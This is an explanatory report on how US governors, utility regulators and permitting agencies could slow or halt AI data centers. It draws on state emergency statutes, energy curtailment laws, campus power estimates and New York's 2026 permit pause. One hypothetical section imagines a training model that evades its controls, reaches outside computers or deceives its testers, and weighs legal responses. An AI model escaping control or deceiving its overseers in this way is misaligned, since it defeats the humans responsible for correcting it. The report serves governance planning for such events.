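# State emergency, utility and permitting powers as a way to halt AI data centers in the United States

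## What a state could halt, and who holds power over it

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that companies use to train artificial intelligence models and run them for customers. In the United States these facilities need land, permits and very large amounts of electricity, and state governments control much of the access to all three. A governor, utility regulator or permitting agency can slow or stop a data center within the limits of state statutes, federal law and the Constitution. In 2026 several states began to do so. New York paused environmental permits for the largest data centers in July, and in August the governor of Texas ordered a pause on projects waiting to join the grid until the state had audited them. Their stated reasons were electricity bills, the environment and the reliability of the grid. Neither state raised the question of whether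 the same powers could be used in an emergency caused by AI.

### Why AI training needs so much power in one place

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the largest sites, counts a group of buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator, stand within roughly 10 km of one another and run chips specialized for AI. A standard Nvidia rack, a little over two meters tall, holds 72 of these chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Computers use roughly half of a data center's electricity and cooling uses about another 40 percent, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a primer for Congress by Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026).

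Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable, takes around 10^26 calculations. No single chip could finish that in a lifetime, so developers spread the work over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The chips run the same program on different portions of the work and periodically stop to combine their results before any of them continues, so one failed chip can hold up tens of thousands of others. Rich Miller, who writes the newsletter *Data Center Richness*, gives this synchronization as a main reason developers put the chips close together on one campus with a very fast network.

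The largest training runs passed 100 megawatts (MW) in 2025. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW). One GW is 1,000 MW, enough for around a million American homes. The forecast is based on computation per model growing four- to fivefold a year. Power demand grows more slowly, at 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, because chips become roughly 26 to 40 percent more energy-efficient each year and longer runs spread the same work over more days.

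Training a large model at a single site is convenient but not strictly necessary. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a developer could spread one very large run over dozens of sites thousands of kilometers apart, and Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. However, before the first gigawatt site opened, Epoch AI tentatively expected single-site training to remain the norm for about two years.

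### Which states hold the largest campuses

The table combines Epoch AI's latest estimates of operating capacity with the planned sizes in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Both columns give IT power, the capacity the computing hardware alone requires. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent, so a campus with 1,000 MW of IT power needs 1,200 to 1,500 MW in all. A dash marks a campus outside the top five on that measure.

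| Campus | State | IT power now (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,531 in 2027 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 in 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 | – |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Wisconsin | – | 2,263 in 2028 |
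| Stargate New Mexico (OpenAI) | New Mexico | – | 1,750 in 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | Louisiana | – | 1,632 in 2028 |

These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five will be off by more than a factor of 1.4. The ranking also changes quickly. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Of the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers worldwide, Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. New York does not appear in the table. A state must have some frontier training within its borders before it can halt any, so on this count Texas matters much more than New York.

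### Three kinds of halt

A state can halt an AI data center by blocking a new facility, delaying its connection to the grid, or stopping one that is already running.

A moratorium temporarily stops approvals for a class of projects, usually to block new ones. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) counted 14 states whose legislatures had considered one by June 2026. Maine's legislature was the first to pass such a bill, but the governor vetoed it. Nearly all of the bills dealt with new construction. The exception was Wisconsin's, which would have prohibited data centers of 100 MW or more from operating until they met certain conditions.

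Delaying a grid connection can hold up a project even after it has its permits or its buildings are up. The utility or the grid operator (the body that balances supply and demand across a region) declines to connect the site until a study, an audit or new power lines are finished. Until then, the computers can't run unless the owner generates power on site. Delay can also keep a campus at its present size. New Carlisle runs at little more than half its planned capacity, so withholding its next increment of power would stop it from growing but leave the existing computers running.

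Only an order against a running facility can interrupt a training run in progress. Many frontier runs last a little over 100 days, and the largest sites take just under two years to go from empty land to operation. A model in training today runs on chips that already have power. If every agency in the country refused every new permit tomorrow, that run would still finish, and the refusals would affect models one or two years away. Cutting the power interrupts the run at once, but the developer normally has a recent saved copy of the half-trained model and can resume from it later or at another site.

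Stopping a running campus is also the least selective of these measures. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand divides about equally among training, experiments and inference (answering users' requests). One campus may do all three for several customers, and a utility that cuts its power stops all of that work for all of them.

### Who decides

Electricity regulation in the United States rests on a bargain from the early 1900s. States gave each utility a monopoly over a territory, and in return, according to Lawson and colleagues, the utility had to submit its rates to a state regulator and serve everyone. The industry lobbied for this arrangement, largely to prevent city ownership, according to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026). Under the duty to serve, a utility still cannot turn a customer away because it dislikes what the customer computes, and it needs some ground in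 the rules to delay service lawfully.

Federal regulation came later. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. It does not regulate retail sales or local distribution, and it has almost no authority over where anyone builds, as JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections* explains. A data center is a retail customer because it buys power for its own use, and the law firm Pillsbury concludes that states keep primary authority over supplying it.

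| Decision-maker | What it controls | Halt most directly within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | Directions to state agencies; emergency declarations; the veto | Any of them, where a statute allows |
| Legislature | The statutes that define every other state body's powers | Any of them |
| Public utility commission | Retail rates, utilities' building plans, terms of service for large customers | Delay; cutoffs through the terms of service |
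| Utility | The physical connection and the service contract | Delay; disconnection where rules or contract permit |
| Grid operator | Reliability studies; the balance of supply and demand from minute to minute | Delay; cuts during a grid emergency |
| Environmental agency | Air and water permits | Blocking; limits on generators at the site |
| County, city or town | Zoning, site plans, building permits | Blocking |
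| FERC | Interstate transmission, wholesale sales, most grid operators' rules | None over a data center directly, though its rules can constrain a state's |

Control over the power supply differs from state to state. Most of Texas has a grid that exchanges no power with its neighbors, so FERC's authority doesn't extend to its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and the state commission has more freedom to act than commissions elsewhere. Much of the Southeast has no independent grid operator, and the utilities run the transmission lines themselves. In Tennessee, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, supplies nearly all of the state's power, which leaves the state commission with very little to withhold from Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

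### One campus, from land purchase to operation

Suppose a developer wants to build a 1 GW campus on farmland, in a state where a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage lines. The developer buys the land, and the county or town must rezone it or approve a site plan. Many projects first meet resistance at this stage. The Rockefeller Institute reports that in May 2026 the town board of Lysander, near Syracuse, voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium while a 300 MW proposal was pending. If a road or power line has to cross state property, the developer also needs an easement from the state.

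Meanwhile the developer applies for interconnection, the process of study, agreement and construction that joins a customer to the grid. A campus of this size connects to the transmission system, and the company that runs those lines generally does the study. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) notes that no federal standard governs it. Engineers check whether the grid could supply the campus during the few hours of the year when demand peaks. If it could not, the campus waits for new lines or power plants, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center. This wait can halt a project without a government order. In June 2026, a 300 MW project in Tonawanda, New York, was on hold because of the grid operator's backlog, before the state had imposed any moratorium.

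The utility then signs a service agreement on terms that the public utility commission has approved. Many commissions now set separate terms for large loads, which are customers whose demand exceeds a set threshold. For one Indiana utility, the threshold is 70 MW for a single site or 150 MW across several, according to *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (McHale and Wiseman, 2026). If the utility has to build a power plant to serve the campus, the commission also rules on the plant.

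Developers seek environmental permits in parallel. Backup diesel generators and on-site gas turbines generally need a Clean Air Act permit before construction starts, usually from the state agency. Smaller data centers often don't need one. Virginia had over 660 data centers in late 2025, but its regulator listed only 184 such permits. A 1 GW campus would probably need one, since plans for a 635 MW project near Massena, New York, include 316 diesel generators. In most states, filling a wetland requires a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers and the state's certification that the work meets water-quality rules. Discharging polluted stormwater or cooling water into a river requires another permit, normally from the state. A gas pipeline needs the state's approval if it stays within the state's borders, or certification from FERC if it forms part of the interstate system.

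A data center takes about two years to build. Until the utility switches on the power, the developer needs a long series of approvals, and any of several officials could stop the project by withholding one. Few approvals remain outstanding after that, although large emitters need an air operating permit, which generally lasts no more than five years before renewal, and the campus needs a constant supply of electricity. To stop a data center that is already running, an official has to take away something the owner already holds, which is legally harder than declining to grant it.

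### Energy as a point of control over AI

Most proposals for governing AI target the models, the chips or the companies, but some writers on AI safety have turned to energy systems. They point out that people can copy software and smuggle chips but can't move a gigawatt campus. Satellites can identify such a campus by its rows of outdoor cooling equipment, and construction takes long enough for officials to react. Utilities, commissions and permitting agencies already regulate these sites, so a legislature could add conditions to an existing process instead of creating a new agency. Few of the proposals involve cutting off a site's power. The milder ones would require operators to disclose who uses the computers and for what, or to prove that an emergency shutdown works, before the site receives its full power supply. Proponents offer these measures as an additional layer of protection, on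 the theory that they would fail in different circumstances from controls on chips.

The main weakness of using energy controls to halt AI is that a state may not know what a data center is computing or for whom. A utility can meter how much power a campus draws, but it cannot tell from the meter whether the power supports a dangerous training run or a video service. Ownership doesn't reliably identify the user either. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Electricity is also much easier to obtain than advanced chips, and an owner can generate it on site. The case for energy controls is therefore good for frontier training at giant sites, but weaker for smaller or more scattered computing.

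None of the 2026 pauses rests on this argument. New York's order gives the state time to write rules that protect the environment and the grid, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), and the governor's office said the rules would also protect electricity customers. The governor of Texas wrote of keeping the grid "stable and reliable." In September the Oregon Governor's Office paused data center requests to use or buy state land, citing water, energy and costs to residents. The public has similar concerns: 65 percent of Americans oppose new data centers in their community, and many of them name energy costs as a chief concern, according to Phenomenal World. An official who wanted to use these powers against a dangerous AI system would have to fit that danger into statutes about power shortages, pollution or rates, or find a statute broad enough to cover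 any kind of emergency.

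## Governors' emergency declarations

General emergency laws are the broadest statutes a governor could use against a dangerous AI system. All fifty governors used these powers during the COVID-19 pandemic, as Schwab recounts in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (2026), and some of their orders closed private businesses. Whether the same laws would cover an AI training run depends on wording that differs by state, most of which legislators wrote for storms, riots and epidemics.

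### From finding to order

An emergency declaration is a governor's formal finding that events meet a statute's conditions for emergency powers. California's governor must find that those conditions exist and must either have a request from a city or county or find that local authority is "inadequate to cope with the emergency," according to Justia's *2009 California Government Code* (2009). The proclamation must be in writing and takes effect as soon as the governor issues it. If nobody can reach the governor, the state's emergency services director may proclaim the emergency, subject to the governor's later approval, under Public.Law's *Government Code section 8588*. New York's governor must find that a disaster "has occurred or may be imminent" and that local governments can't respond adequately, under Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 28*. The three states examined here, California,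 Texas and New York, don't require a court or the legislature to approve a declaration first. A governor could therefore declare an emergency and issue an order under it on the same day, faster than any permit or utility proceeding.

Definitions of an emergency are broad. California's Emergency Services Act, in the text published by FindLaw, covers "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril to the safety of persons and property." The causes it lists include fire, epidemic, "cyberterrorism" and, at the end, "other conditions." The danger must also be more than any single city or county could control.

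The Texas Government Code's *Emergency Management* chapter defines a disaster to include an "imminent threat of widespread or severe damage, injury, or loss of life or property" from "any natural or man-made cause." Its examples include a "cybersecurity event" and any "other public calamity requiring emergency action."

New York's article 2-B covers an "imminent, impending or urgent threat" of such damage and lists a "cyber event" as a possible cause, according to the New York State Senate's *Natural and man-made disasters; policy; definitions*. None of the three definitions mentions artificial intelligence, and none requires harm to have already occurred. Governors routinely act on forecasts. In November 2022, New York's governor declared an emergency in several western counties because a storm was expected to "create hazardous conditions," according to Albany Law School's *Exploring the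 Emergency Powers of the Governor in New York State*.

### The powers a declaration opens

To stop anything, a governor who has declared an emergency must also give an order under one of the powers the declaration opens. The most familiar is the power to suspend rules. A Texas governor may suspend agency rules and the statutes that set procedures for state business if following them would delay the disaster response. According to FindLaw's *Suspension of other laws*, New York's governor may suspend specific provisions of any statute or local law for up to 30 days at a time, but must make only "the minimum deviation" from the law that the disaster requires. Suspension could free an agency or a utility from a rule that makes it wait before acting against a data center, but it doesn't oblige the data center to do anything.

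In Texas, a governor who considers it necessary for the disaster response can commandeer (take over) "any private property," and California's act gives its governor a similar power. A Texas governor may also control who enters and leaves a disaster area and "the occupancy of premises" within it. County judges and mayors in Texas have the same power over premises in their territory, but a local declaration lapses after seven days unless the local governing body agrees to continue it.

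Finally, a governor can direct the state's own agencies. During a disaster, the governor of Texas is "commander in chief" of every state agency, board and commission that has emergency responsibilities. Section 8627 of California's act goes further, giving the governor complete authority over state agencies and, inside the designated area, all of the state's police power (its general authority to protect health and safety). New York's governor has a narrower power to direct agencies to assist, including with temporary emergency work on private land, under *N.Y. Executive Law Section 29* (Public.Law).

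### How long an emergency lasts

| | California | Texas | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a declaration | No fixed limit | 30 days | Up to six months |
| Who can renew it | No renewal needed | Governor | Governor |
| How the legislature can end it | Concurrent resolution | A law | Concurrent resolution |

A governor can veto a law but not a concurrent resolution. The Texas legislature has to pass a law to end an emergency, so it would probably need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to do so over the governor's objection. It also meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, and only the governor can call it back in between. A Texas governor could therefore renew a halt every 30 days for many months before legislators had a chance to vote on it.

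In Alaska, a disaster proclamation lapses after 30 days unless the legislature extends it, according to Ballotpedia's *Sources of state emergency power authority, 2020* (2020), and Kentucky has a similar rule for the governor's emergency orders. If the legislature does nothing, the halt therefore ends in Alaska or Kentucky but continues in Texas.

### Energy emergencies

Some states have a separate statute for energy shortages. Governors in at least 14 states can declare an energy emergency distinct from other emergencies, according to the National Governors Association's guide *Executive Authority During Energy Emergencies*, revised in 2021. These statutes deal directly with how private customers use power, which general disaster laws rarely do. Most allow rationing (dividing a limited supply among users) or curtailment (making customers reduce or stop their use).

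The statutes that the National Governors Association reproduces vary widely. In New Jersey, once the governor proclaims an energy emergency, a state commissioner may order any person to "cease the use of any energy form." Utah's governor may impose involuntary curtailments on all suppliers and consumers. Ohio's governor may restrict energy consumption by industrial and commercial establishments, which would presumably include Meta's Prometheus campus. The governor of Indiana, where Amazon runs its New Carlisle data center campus, may impose curtailments "according to the nature of the end use." That wording could let a governor cut power to AI training before hospitals or homes, and perhaps before other computing, if officials could tell the two apart.

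In Virginia, which has hundreds of data centers, the governor can order power plants to generate more during an electric emergency, but the statute does not authorize the governor to make customers use less. Texas defines an "energy emergency" as a shortage of petroleum, natural gas or liquid fuel. A shortage of electricity alone does not qualify, though a severe one could still meet the general definition of a disaster.

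Michigan's 1982 statute lets the governor declare an emergency when "an impending or present energy shortage" endangers residents' health, safety or welfare, according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market research group in Michigan. A heat wave that left a utility short of power in an area with a large data center could meet that test. The group says a shortage in a single town might be enough. The governor may act with or without a warning from the state's energy advisory committee.

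The governor may then limit the hours and days when commercial and industrial buildings are open, along with their lighting and indoor temperature. These limits would have little effect on a data center, whose computers can run with very few people in the building. A more useful clause lets the governor set the "conditions under which energy resources may be sold to consumers." The governor could plausibly use it to forbid the utility to sell power to very large customers until supplies recover. The governor could also direct suppliers to serve hospitals, schools and other essential users.

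The emergency expires after 90 days. Only the legislature can extend it, and a majority of both chambers can end it sooner. Many frontier training runs last longer than 90 days, so even a full-length emergency might only delay a run.

Governors have used their energy emergency powers much more mildly than the text of the laws allows. The National Governors Association's list of notable orders includes four Michigan energy emergencies from 2013 to 2021, and all four relaxed rules for truckers carrying fuel. The strictest measure on the list may be New Jersey's gasoline rationing in November 2012, when the governor let drivers in 12 counties buy gasoline only on odd or even days.

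These statutes are hard to use in an AI emergency because they require an energy shortage. A model that evades its developer's controls doesn't cause a shortage unless it also damages the power system. A governor who declared a shortage as a pretext would need evidence of one, and data published by grid operators could disprove it. The statutes are therefore useful against a data center mainly when the grid is short of power for some other reason.

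### A model that evades its controls

Suppose a developer tells the governor that a model in training has evaded its controls and gained access to computers outside the data center campus. Engineers do not yet know what it has done there. Nobody has been hurt, but the governor declares an emergency and orders the campus to stop operating. The company that owns the site wants to keep the computers running while the developer investigates.

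The first dispute would be over whether this is an emergency. New York's wording fits best because it requires only an "urgent" threat of a disaster that "may be imminent." In Texas the governor would have to show an imminent threat of widespread or severe harm. An intrusion into outside computers looks like a "cybersecurity event," a term not explained in the chapter's definitions, but the intrusion alone might not threaten severe damage. California's "extreme peril" does not require physical injury. However, "cyberterrorism" suggests a human attacker, so the governor would probably have to rely on "other conditions." Courts often read such general words to cover only things similar to the items listed before them.

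A governor's case for declaring an emergency would depend on what the model had done as much as on the wording of the state's statute. The case would be strong in any of the three states if the model had broken into a hospital network or a utility's control system. If it had only deceived its testers and never left the campus, the governor would be relying on a prediction about what it might do later, and experts disagree about that. Storm warnings are based on long records of earlier storms, but there is no comparable record of AI systems escaping control.

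Small differences in wording also matter in other states' definitions of an emergency. According to Ballotpedia, Alabama's 2020 definition included "technological failure or accident," which seems closer to the case of AI data centers than anything in the three larger states' definitions. But the section that gave Alabama's governor emergency powers required a finding of an attack, a major natural disaster or a public health emergency, so a technological failure might have met the definition without giving the governor those powers. Alaska's definition listed specific causes, including certain equipment failures and credible threats of terrorist attack, and had no clause for other causes.

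#### Whether the order reaches the computers

A governor who validly declared an emergency would still need a power that covers private computing. California's governor has the strongest claim to one, because the state's police power ordinarily includes authority to stop dangerous private activity. However, none of the largest data center campuses in Epoch AI's ranking is in California.

Texas does have one, at Abilene, where Oracle runs a campus for OpenAI. Chapter 418 doesn't expressly let the governor order a business to stop operating. The governor could use control over "the occupancy of premises" to clear people out of the buildings, but the chips could keep training the model without them. The stronger legal basis is the power to commandeer "any private property" necessary to cope with the disaster. The state would take temporary control of the campus, and its officials would then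 have the computers shut down.

Each side could find support elsewhere in the chapter. Since 2021, the chapter has barred anyone from using it to "prohibit or restrict the business or operations" of firearms makers and sellers. The state could argue that legislators would not have needed this exception unless the governor could restrict other businesses. The company could point to a section that lets the governor disconnect a computer network from the Internet during a "substantial external threat," but only if state agencies use the network or it receives security services from the state. The company would say that legislators would have used that section to give the governor power over private computers if they had wanted to. The state could reply that the limit applies only to the authority in that section and does not affect the power to commandeer property. The state's argument seems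 somewhat better, because "any private property" is plain language, but this is far from certain.

New York's governor is in the weakest position of the three. In 2020 the law allowed the governor to "issue any directive" in the kinds of disaster it listed, according to Justia's *Suspension of Other Laws* (2020), but the current text doesn't contain those words. The governor can still alter legal requirements while suspending them, but using that power to issue an order against one company would be hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement that any departure from existing law be as small as possible.

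A county executive, mayor or town supervisor in New York has a more direct power than the governor. Under the New York State Senate's *Local state of emergency; local emergency orders by chief executive*, these officials may designate zones where "the occupancy and use of buildings" is forbidden, which would cover a data center's computers as well as its staff. On paper, a small town's supervisor could close a gigawatt campus for five days and renew the order every five days while the local emergency lasted. The governor could request such an order but not require it, because the statute lets the governor direct local executives only after a radiological accident.

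#### Enforcement and compensation

The criminal penalties for violating emergency orders are small for a company that spends billions of dollars on a campus. In New York, knowingly violating a local emergency order is a class B misdemeanor. In Texas, an emergency plan may make it an offense to disobey the plan or an order under it, but the punishment can't exceed a $1,000 fine and 180 days in jail, according to Counsel Stack's *Penalty for Violation of Emergency Management Plan* (2026). The prospect of jail might influence an individual manager. To stop the company, the state would more likely seek an injunction, whose violation can bring much larger fines, or send police to the site.

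Police can secure a building but probably don't know how to stop a training run safely. They would need the operator's engineers, or they would have to cut the electricity, which raises separate legal questions. The order would also need to cover saved copies of the model. Texas's power over private property may extend to copies stored in the state, but none of these statutes specifically addresses software.

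In the hypothetical, the developer reported the problem, which makes cooperation more likely. Emergency powers might then be useful mainly for overriding the site's owner, or for giving the developer legal cover to break its contracts with customers. They would be much less effective against a developer that concealed the incident, because the governor would have no basis for a finding.

Texas pays for property only if it was "commandeered or otherwise used" to cope with a disaster on the orders of the governor or the state's disaster forces, according to Counsel Stack's *Compensation for Services and Property* (2026). The owner of a commandeered campus could file a claim with the Texas Division of Emergency Management, but if the governor only ordered the owner to shut down, the state could argue that it had not used the property and owed nothing under the statute. A Texas governor would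 have to choose between commandeering the campus, which has firmer legal support but could be very expensive, and ordering a shutdown, which would cost the state less but which a court is more likely to strike down.

California's act likewise requires the state to pay the reasonable value of property it commandeers. New York's section on local emergency orders does not provide compensation for the owner of a closed building. In all three states, the owner might also bring a constitutional claim for compensation.

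### Limits added since 2020

Governors have less freedom to use emergency powers now than they had at the start of the pandemic. Schwab counts 15 states that have since passed laws restricting those powers, and adds Michigan, where a court reduced them. These 16 states have about 43 percent of the US population. The 15 include Tennessee, Indiana, Texas and Ohio, which have the four largest operating campuses in Epoch AI's ranking.

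Some of the new laws set time limits, the shortest of which is ten days. Others forbid particular measures, such as closing businesses. The second kind would be a greater obstacle to a halt, because a ban on closing businesses might prevent the order altogether, while ten days could be long enough to secure a model and brief the legislature. Texas's restrictions are narrower. Its 2021 amendments protect firearms businesses and urgent medical procedures, and stop local officials from halting construction during a pandemic. None of these provisions would prevent the governor from commandeering a data center.

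California still allows open-ended emergencies, but AB 1835, a bill introduced in February 2026, would end any emergency after 90 days unless the legislature voted to extend it. The bill would also make clear that a governor cannot use emergency powers to create or amend state law. Supporters cite the COVID-19 emergency, which lasted nearly three years. According to California Policy Center's *AB 1835* (2026), the last action on the bill was its referral to the Assembly's emergency management committee.

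Scholars disagree about whether such limits are wise. Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, calls the recent laws a shortsighted overcorrection, because legislatures are slow and many meet only part of the year. Schwab would keep governors' powers but have the legislature convene automatically in an emergency and let it change individual orders. Postell, who surveyed emergency powers across the states, favors limits on how long declarations last. Postell would also give emergency statutes expiration dates, so that governors can't apply old laws to emergencies their drafters never imagined.

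Using a 1975 disaster act like Texas's to halt AI training would be a clear example of what Postell wants to prevent. But an AI emergency is also the kind of unforeseen danger for which legislatures wrote clauses such as "other conditions." Schwab's proposal suits this hypothetical better, because the governor could act on the first day and legislators would soon have to decide whether to continue the halt. Postell's expiration dates would have the separate benefit of forcing legislatures to decide in advance whether the statute should cover an AI emergency.

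### Legislatures and continuity of government

State legislatures may also have their own emergency powers. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) notes that 35 state constitutions contain some version of a "continuity of government" clause. The federal government circulated a template for these clauses at the height of the Cold War so that states could keep functioning after an attack. Legislatures have rarely invoked them, and courts have not settled what events trigger them or what powers they give.

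Frazier expects AI to disrupt states' infrastructure, elections or economies, and thinks the pandemic left many governors with less legal authority and public support for sweeping orders. Legislatures have gained some of that authority, so Frazier thinks they should work out what their continuity clauses allow before a crisis begins.

The wording again differs by state. According to the New York State Senate's *Continuity of state and local governmental operations in periods of emergency*, New York's clause applies to emergencies "caused by enemy attack or by disasters (natural or otherwise)." That could include a disaster caused by AI. Arizona's clause covers only "disasters caused by enemy attack," according to Justia's *Continuity of governmental operations in emergency*. A foreign government's AI-assisted attack on Arizona's power grid might qualify, but an accident at an American developer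 almost certainly would not.

Both clauses direct the legislature to arrange for temporary successors to public officials and to adopt other measures "necessary and proper" for keeping government running. This purpose limits their use against a data center. In the hypothetical, every official is still at work, so a legislature that wanted to stop the training run would have to use its ordinary power to pass laws. The clauses would be more relevant if an AI system had already disrupted the state government.

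They could still help a legislature act quickly. *State Constitutions in a 9/11 World* (2009) describes how legislatures in many states have used them to pass laws in advance that waive quorum requirements and other procedural rules during an emergency. If a cyberattack kept legislators from meeting, such a law could let a smaller group vote on whether to extend a governor's order. In states where the order would otherwise lapse after 30 days, that vote could decide whether it stays in force.

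## Permits to build and to run generators

A governor can also slow data centers without declaring an emergency. State agencies issue most of the environmental permits that a large campus needs, and a governor who supervises those agencies can tell them to stop issuing permits. New York's governor did this in July 2026. A permit pause can block an unbuilt campus but rarely affects one that is already running. The exception is a campus that depends on its own gas turbines for power, because the turbines need air permits.

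### What an agency can withhold

Air permits matter most. Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting national air quality standards. According to a court brief published by Earthjustice, an environmental law group, the plan must be at least as strict as the federal template and becomes enforceable under federal law once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves it. In places with clean air, anyone seeking a permit to build a major new source of pollution has to install the best available pollution controls and show that the source won't push pollution above the standards. In places that already fail a standard, the applicant generally has to obtain offsets, which are emissions cuts from other polluters nearby.

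A data center needs an air permit for its generators but not for its computers. A developer who can't get a permit for hundreds of diesel backup generators might use grid power with battery backup instead, since a training run can resume from a saved copy after an outage. A developer who plans to generate most of the power on site has fewer alternatives.

Developers also have ways around some of the other approvals.

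| Approval | What a developer can't do without it | A possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Air construction permit | Install large turbines or many diesel generators | Grid power with battery backup |
| Water withdrawal permit | Pump large volumes from a river or aquifer | Buy water from a town, or reuse cooling water |
| Discharge permit | Release cooling water into a river | Send it to a town's sewage plant |
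| Environmental review | Obtain the discretionary permits that depend on it | Build in a state without such a law |

New York agencies must finish a study called an environmental review before they grant any discretionary permit, meaning one they may refuse or attach conditions to based on their own judgment. One unfinished review can therefore hold up several permits at once. Texas has no general law requiring such reviews.

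### New York's Executive Order 62

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. It directs New York's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to hold applications for discretionary approvals "in abeyance" if they are for data centers able to use 50 MW or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The agency leaves the applications undecided without rejecting them, so developers can resume them when the pause ends. The order covers permits to expand data centers as well as permits to build them (Kosek and Lee, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, 2026).

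The pause lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, completes a generic environmental impact statement, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). A generic statement covers a whole class of projects instead of one site. For this one, the department must examine how large data centers affect the grid, water supplies, air quality and nearby communities. It had 60 days to open a proceeding, in which it takes public comments and prepares the statement with DEC, according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). DEC must also report within 12 months on whether the state's water withdrawal rules need to change for customers of this size.

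The governor's press release announced a moratorium of up to one year, but the order itself sets no deadline for the impact statement. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) pointed out the mismatch on the day of the signing and expected it to cause uncertainty for developers. If the study takes two years, the order as written would keep the permits on hold for that long. A governor could also revoke the order at any time.

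The pause applies only to projects whose permit applications DEC had not declared complete before Hochul signed the order, according to PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026). That cutoff probably reflects New York's permitting law, which starts the agency's deadline for a decision once an application is complete. The order also does not cover data centers below 50 MW or permits that an agency must issue to anyone who meets fixed requirements. Counties and towns can still rezone land and approve site plans, because the order directs only state agencies. A developer could spend the year collecting local approvals and be ready to build when DEC resumes work.

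The order affects a lot of proposed construction. It cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests in the grid operator's queue as of May 2026, more than 8 GW of which arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Many of those projects might never have gone ahead, since developers often apply in several places before choosing a site. Hochul said that 30 applications were pending and that their scale helped persuade her to act. In May she had told reporters she was not considering "a flat-out moratorium," but by October the pause was a centerpiece of her reelection campaign, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

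#### An order without an emergency

Hochul issued Executive Order 62 under her ordinary authority to direct state agencies, without declaring an emergency. Unlike an emergency declaration under New York's disaster law, the order doesn't have to be renewed every six months, and the legislature can't end it by concurrent resolution. But without an emergency declaration, Hochul can't suspend statutes, so DEC must still comply with any deadline or duty the legislature has imposed on it. A developer who thinks DEC has failed to comply can sue.

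A governor worried about a dangerous AI system could quickly copy the form of Executive Order 62, but giving the agency a reason for the pause would be harder. DEC decides permits on grounds such as emissions, water and wetlands, not on the danger that a model might escape its developer's control. The order fits the agency's work because Hochul's stated concerns were largely environmental. A similar order about AI would be easier to defend in court if it rested on real environmental questions, but the pause would then have to end when the agency answered them, even if the AI system were no safer.

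### The legislature's broader bill

New York's legislature had already passed a stronger measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642/A11560), on June 4, in the last hours of its session. The Senate approved it 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

| | Executive Order 62 | S10642/A11560 |
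|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center covered | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Length of the pause | Until the impact statement is complete | One year |
| Form | Governor's direction to agencies | Statute |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Passed, but not signed |

The bill would also require public hearings and an environmental impact report, set targets for renewable energy and efficiency, and have the state's utility commission create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*. The bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, also lists labor protections among its provisions in the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Many of these rules would outlast the one-year pause, and a later governor could not revoke them.

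The 20 MW threshold matters a great deal to residents near a proposed 30 MW data center, which the higher threshold would not cover. It matters much less for frontier training, because a single site big enough for one of the largest runs would exceed either threshold. There, it would help mainly against a developer who tried to spread one run over several 40 MW sites.

By July, Hochul had signed the executive order but not S10642. The bill was still on its way to her desk on December 2, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*. Gonzalez spoke at a rally that day, and many upstate residents and environmental advocates want Hochul to sign the bill. Some outlets misreported its status, including Tom's Hardware, whose July article *New York enacts one-year data center ban* said Hochul had signed it into law.

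The six-month wait is normal in New York, where the legislature can hold a bill for months after passing it, and the governor's time to sign or veto it starts only once the legislature delivers it. If Hochul vetoes the bill, the majorities that passed it in June would be just large enough to override her, which takes 42 of the 63 senators and 100 of the 150 Assembly members. But that legislature's term ends at the end of the year, so the bill's supporters would have only a few weeks to try.

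### Maine, other states and local governments

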